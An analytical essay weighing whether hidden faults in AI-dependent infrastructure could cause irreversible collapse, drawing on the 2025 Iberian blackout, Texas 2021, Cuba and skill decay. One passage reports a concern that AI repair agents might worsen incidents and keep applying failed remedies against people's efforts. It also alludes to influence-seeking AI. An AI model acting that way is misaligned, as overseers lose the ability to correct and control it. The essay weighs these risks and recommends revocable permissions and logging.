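In a 2009 review in *Nature*, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described signs that systems as different as lakes, climates and financial markets may show before a tipping point. The main one is "critical slowing down", in which the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. A disturbance that shrinks by half every hour is almost gone within a day, but one that shrinks by 1% an hour takes 69 hours to halve. Slower recovery also makes fluctuations larger and each measurement more like the previous one, and researchers can look for both changes in ordinary records.

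Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on signals like these, and she suggests testing models of them against historical data and controlled experiments. But Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that researchers who look back only at systems known to have shifted can find apparent warnings even where the shift happened by chance. False alarms would also be a practical problem. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 systems, of which 10 are approaching a tipping point. If the signal detects 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the regulator gets 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

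Warnings can also fail to appear. In 2010, Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen reported finding no early-warning signal in ice-core records of abrupt warming during the last ice age. They concluded that random fluctuations had probably caused the shifts. A large enough shock can push a system past a tipping point without any earlier loss of resilience.

Latent faults are likely to produce misses for another reason, which is that critical slowing down can reveal that a system is losing slack but won't reveal a fault that has no effect until the load crosses a fixed threshold. In the payments case, a burst that leaves a backlog of 1,900 requests makes customers wait 1.9 seconds. That causes no retries, so the backlog clears as quickly as it did under the old timeout. A backlog of 2,100 starts the retries. An engineer who measured recovery only from small bursts would see no slowing.

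People can respond correctly to a warning and still have a disaster. On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 Spanish time. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, reports that operators had seen two episodes of unusual oscillations in the previous half hour and acted to reduce them. By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and everything was within its normal range. According to slides for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the measures worked but also raised the voltage. High voltage then made generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further. The automatic defences could not stop the collapse because they worked by cutting off customers, which corrects a shortage of power.

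### Restarting a grid from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps and controls run on it. After a total blackout, operators can bring in power from a neighbouring grid or use the few "black-start" plants, often hydroelectric, that can start without outside power. They then connect other stations and customers gradually, keeping supply and demand in balance.

Spain had help from neighbouring grids and from its own plants that could restart independently. ENTSO-E's timeline shows a line to France working again after 11 minutes and one to Morocco after 31, and several Spanish hydroelectric plants began their own restarts within the first hour. Portugal's two black-start plants succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after failed attempts, and a line from Spain began helping at 18:36. Operators finished restoring Portugal's transmission grid at 00:22 and Spain's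 at about 04:00. Grid companies and large customers had trouble communicating during the restart, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

The restart was quick partly because the rest of Europe disconnected itself in time and kept its power. A fault in software that many countries' grids share could remove that help and also disable the black-start plants. If a country has four of these plants and each independently has a 20% chance of failing to start, all four fail in about one in 600 blackouts. Adding a 1% chance that a shared fault disables all four makes this about seven times as likely.

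In February 2021, a winter storm shut down power stations across Texas. The grid's operator said it had been less than five minutes from a total blackout that might have lasted weeks. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that nine of the 13 main black-start generators, which are used to restart the grid after a total blackout, had trouble at some point during the storm. The same cold affected both the grid and the equipment for restarting it.

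Operators need working communications to restart a power grid. Control rooms and telephone networks have backup batteries and generators, but many sites can run for only hours, or for as long as someone brings fuel. If a restart takes longer than that, operators lose the communications they need to coordinate it, which delays it further. Longer-lasting batteries break this loop, as Korkali and colleagues note, and are one of the simplest defences. The Iberian panel's recommendations on restarting also cover black-start equipment, testing and communication.

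Cuba's experience is closer to what advocates of the accumulation argument fear. Its grid could not import power from neighbouring countries, and it was short of fuel and spare parts. In October 2024 the failure of one power station blacked out the whole country, and it took about four days to fully restore power. The grid collapsed again that December, and in March and September 2025. Its loss of resilience made failures more frequent and slower to repair, but engineers restarted the grid each time.

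Physical damage would delay a restart much more than faulty code would. Engineers can reinstall software from a copy, but a large transformer can take two years or more to replace. A shared fault that destroyed hundreds of transformers would therefore be far more serious than one that switched them off. However, protective devices that don't rely on the faulty software should prevent much of that damage.

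### Skills that people stop using

Operators may also have forgotten how to run a system by hand. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle rare emergencies, which require more skill even though people now get less practice.

Evidence from medicine suggests that skills can fade quickly. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed doctors at four Polish centres who started using AI to help them find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before they started using it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

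In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with various kinds of automation switched off. The pilots were rusty but could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position and working out which instrument had failed. Restarting a power grid or a payment network involves mostly tasks of this kind.

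Staff turnover removes skills permanently. If 10% of a control room's staff leave each year and their replacements never learn to work without AI, the share of staff with that skill falls to half in under seven years and to about a fifth in 15. Fallback procedures decay too. Phone numbers change, paper forms run out, and a manual written for an old system may be wrong for the new one.

An organisation that has lost a skill can usually relearn it from manuals, retired staff or foreign colleagues. Lost skills make a collapse irreversible only if people run out of essentials such as clean water or food before they relearn enough to restore the supply. Faults accumulated over a few years are unlikely to make a collapse irreversible on their own. A generation of complete dependence on AI would be more dangerous. Regular drills without AI would show how much skill had been lost.

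### When agents run the repairs

Companies are starting to consider AI agents for the repairs as well. The entrepreneur Boris Tane has proposed that agents handle a company's software incidents first and call a person only when they are stuck. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), who writes about how complex software fails, expects this to work in many cases. But he worries that agents could fail to recognise that an incident is beyond them and make it worse by trying to fix it. People would then join late and have to understand both the original failure and everything the agents had done since. They might even have to fight agents that keep applying the same failed remedy.

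The claim that a large failure could become irreversible is a forecast, but retry storms show how a sensible recovery mechanism can prolong a failure. In a retry storm, programs keep resending failed requests to a server that is already overloaded. An agent that keeps restarting overloaded servers could prolong an outage in a similar way, on a larger scale. Agents also need data centres, power and network connections, so an outage may disable them along with the systems they are supposed to repair. A company that has dismissed most of its engineers would then have to wait for its AI supplier to recover before it could repair its own systems.

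Most of these problems have ordinary remedies. A company can make agents' repair permissions easy to revoke, log every action the agents take, and keep enough engineers who know the system. People can also switch off an agent that is merely mistaken, unlike the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's account of a correlated automation failure.

### Societies that collapsed and recovered

Kasirzadeh argues that global interdependence makes a modern collapse different from those humanity has survived. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

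Because regions now depend more on each other, a collapse could spread further than before, and survivors in one region could no longer count on another to help them recover. Around 1200 BC, several states in the eastern Mediterranean that traded with each other collapsed within a few decades, and Greece lost the use of writing for roughly 400 years. The Greeks regained it by adapting the alphabet of the neighbouring Phoenicians, whose own writing had survived.

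COVID-19 is also an example of recovery. It killed millions of people, but essential services continued in most places, and the same global connections that spread the virus helped scientists develop and distribute vaccines within about a year. Interdependence can therefore spread repairs as well as failures. Regions also differ in how much they rely on shared systems, and a software fault would do little harm to a farming community that uses little software.

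Toby Ord is fairly optimistic about recovery. In *The Precipice* (2020), he observes that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's population without ending European civilization. He adds that civilization arose independently in several parts of the world, and that survivors of a modern collapse would start with advantages the first builders lacked, including domesticated crops and animals, books, and scrap metal from ruined cities. William MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), but worries that people have used up much of the easily accessible coal a second industrial revolution might need.

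Luke Kemp, who studies the history of collapse, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that people in many early states could leave a failing empire and go back to farming or herding, whereas most people today depend on industrial systems and don't have the skills to live without them. This is a good reason to expect more deaths in a modern collapse, but weaker evidence that the survivors could never rebuild, since hundreds of millions of people still farm on a small scale.

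Unlike most other causes of collapse, a hidden software fault does nothing once the program stops running. A pathogen can keep killing, and a changed climate can last for centuries. After a software failure, survivors could rebuild with older or simpler software, or with none.

### Outages, disasters and collapse

Strong evidence shows that latent faults and poor resilience can cause long outages. Nationwide blackouts have happened repeatedly without AI being involved, and Cuba's lasted for days. A shared fault in widely used control software could plausibly stop essential services in several countries for a similar time, and for longer if it damaged equipment.

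Disasters with many deaths are also plausible, but most of the evidence requires extrapolation. Officials attributed eight deaths to the Iberian blackout. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated that Spain had 167 more deaths over three days than expected without the blackout, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. It found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week, perhaps because some of those who died were already very frail. An earlier paper, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimated 147 extra deaths in Spain, with a range that included zero.

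That blackout lasted about ten hours in mild weather. The Texas storm, in which millions of people lost power for up to several days in freezing temperatures, killed 246 people by the state's official count. An outage of several weeks across many countries could kill far more, especially if water and medical supplies failed. No modern industrial country has gone through one, so any estimate of the death toll is largely guesswork.

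The evidence for unrecoverable collapse is weak. None of these blackouts prevented a society from rebuilding, and the models of cascades describe how failures spread but leave out repair. To cause such a collapse, an accident would have to disable essential systems almost everywhere, keep them down until supplies ran out, and leave the survivors permanently unable to rebuild. The last step is the hardest to explain without a war, a pandemic or a hostile AI, any of which could be catastrophic even in a society with few hidden faults. Hidden faults could still make such a disaster worse by slowing the response.

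Governments could learn more about the earlier steps without waiting for a disaster. A country could rehearse restarting part of its grid with no power from its neighbours, no public telephone network and no AI agents, and time the restart. If it takes two days and hospitals have fuel for five, the margin is three days. Repeating the exercise every few years would show whether that margin is shrinking.
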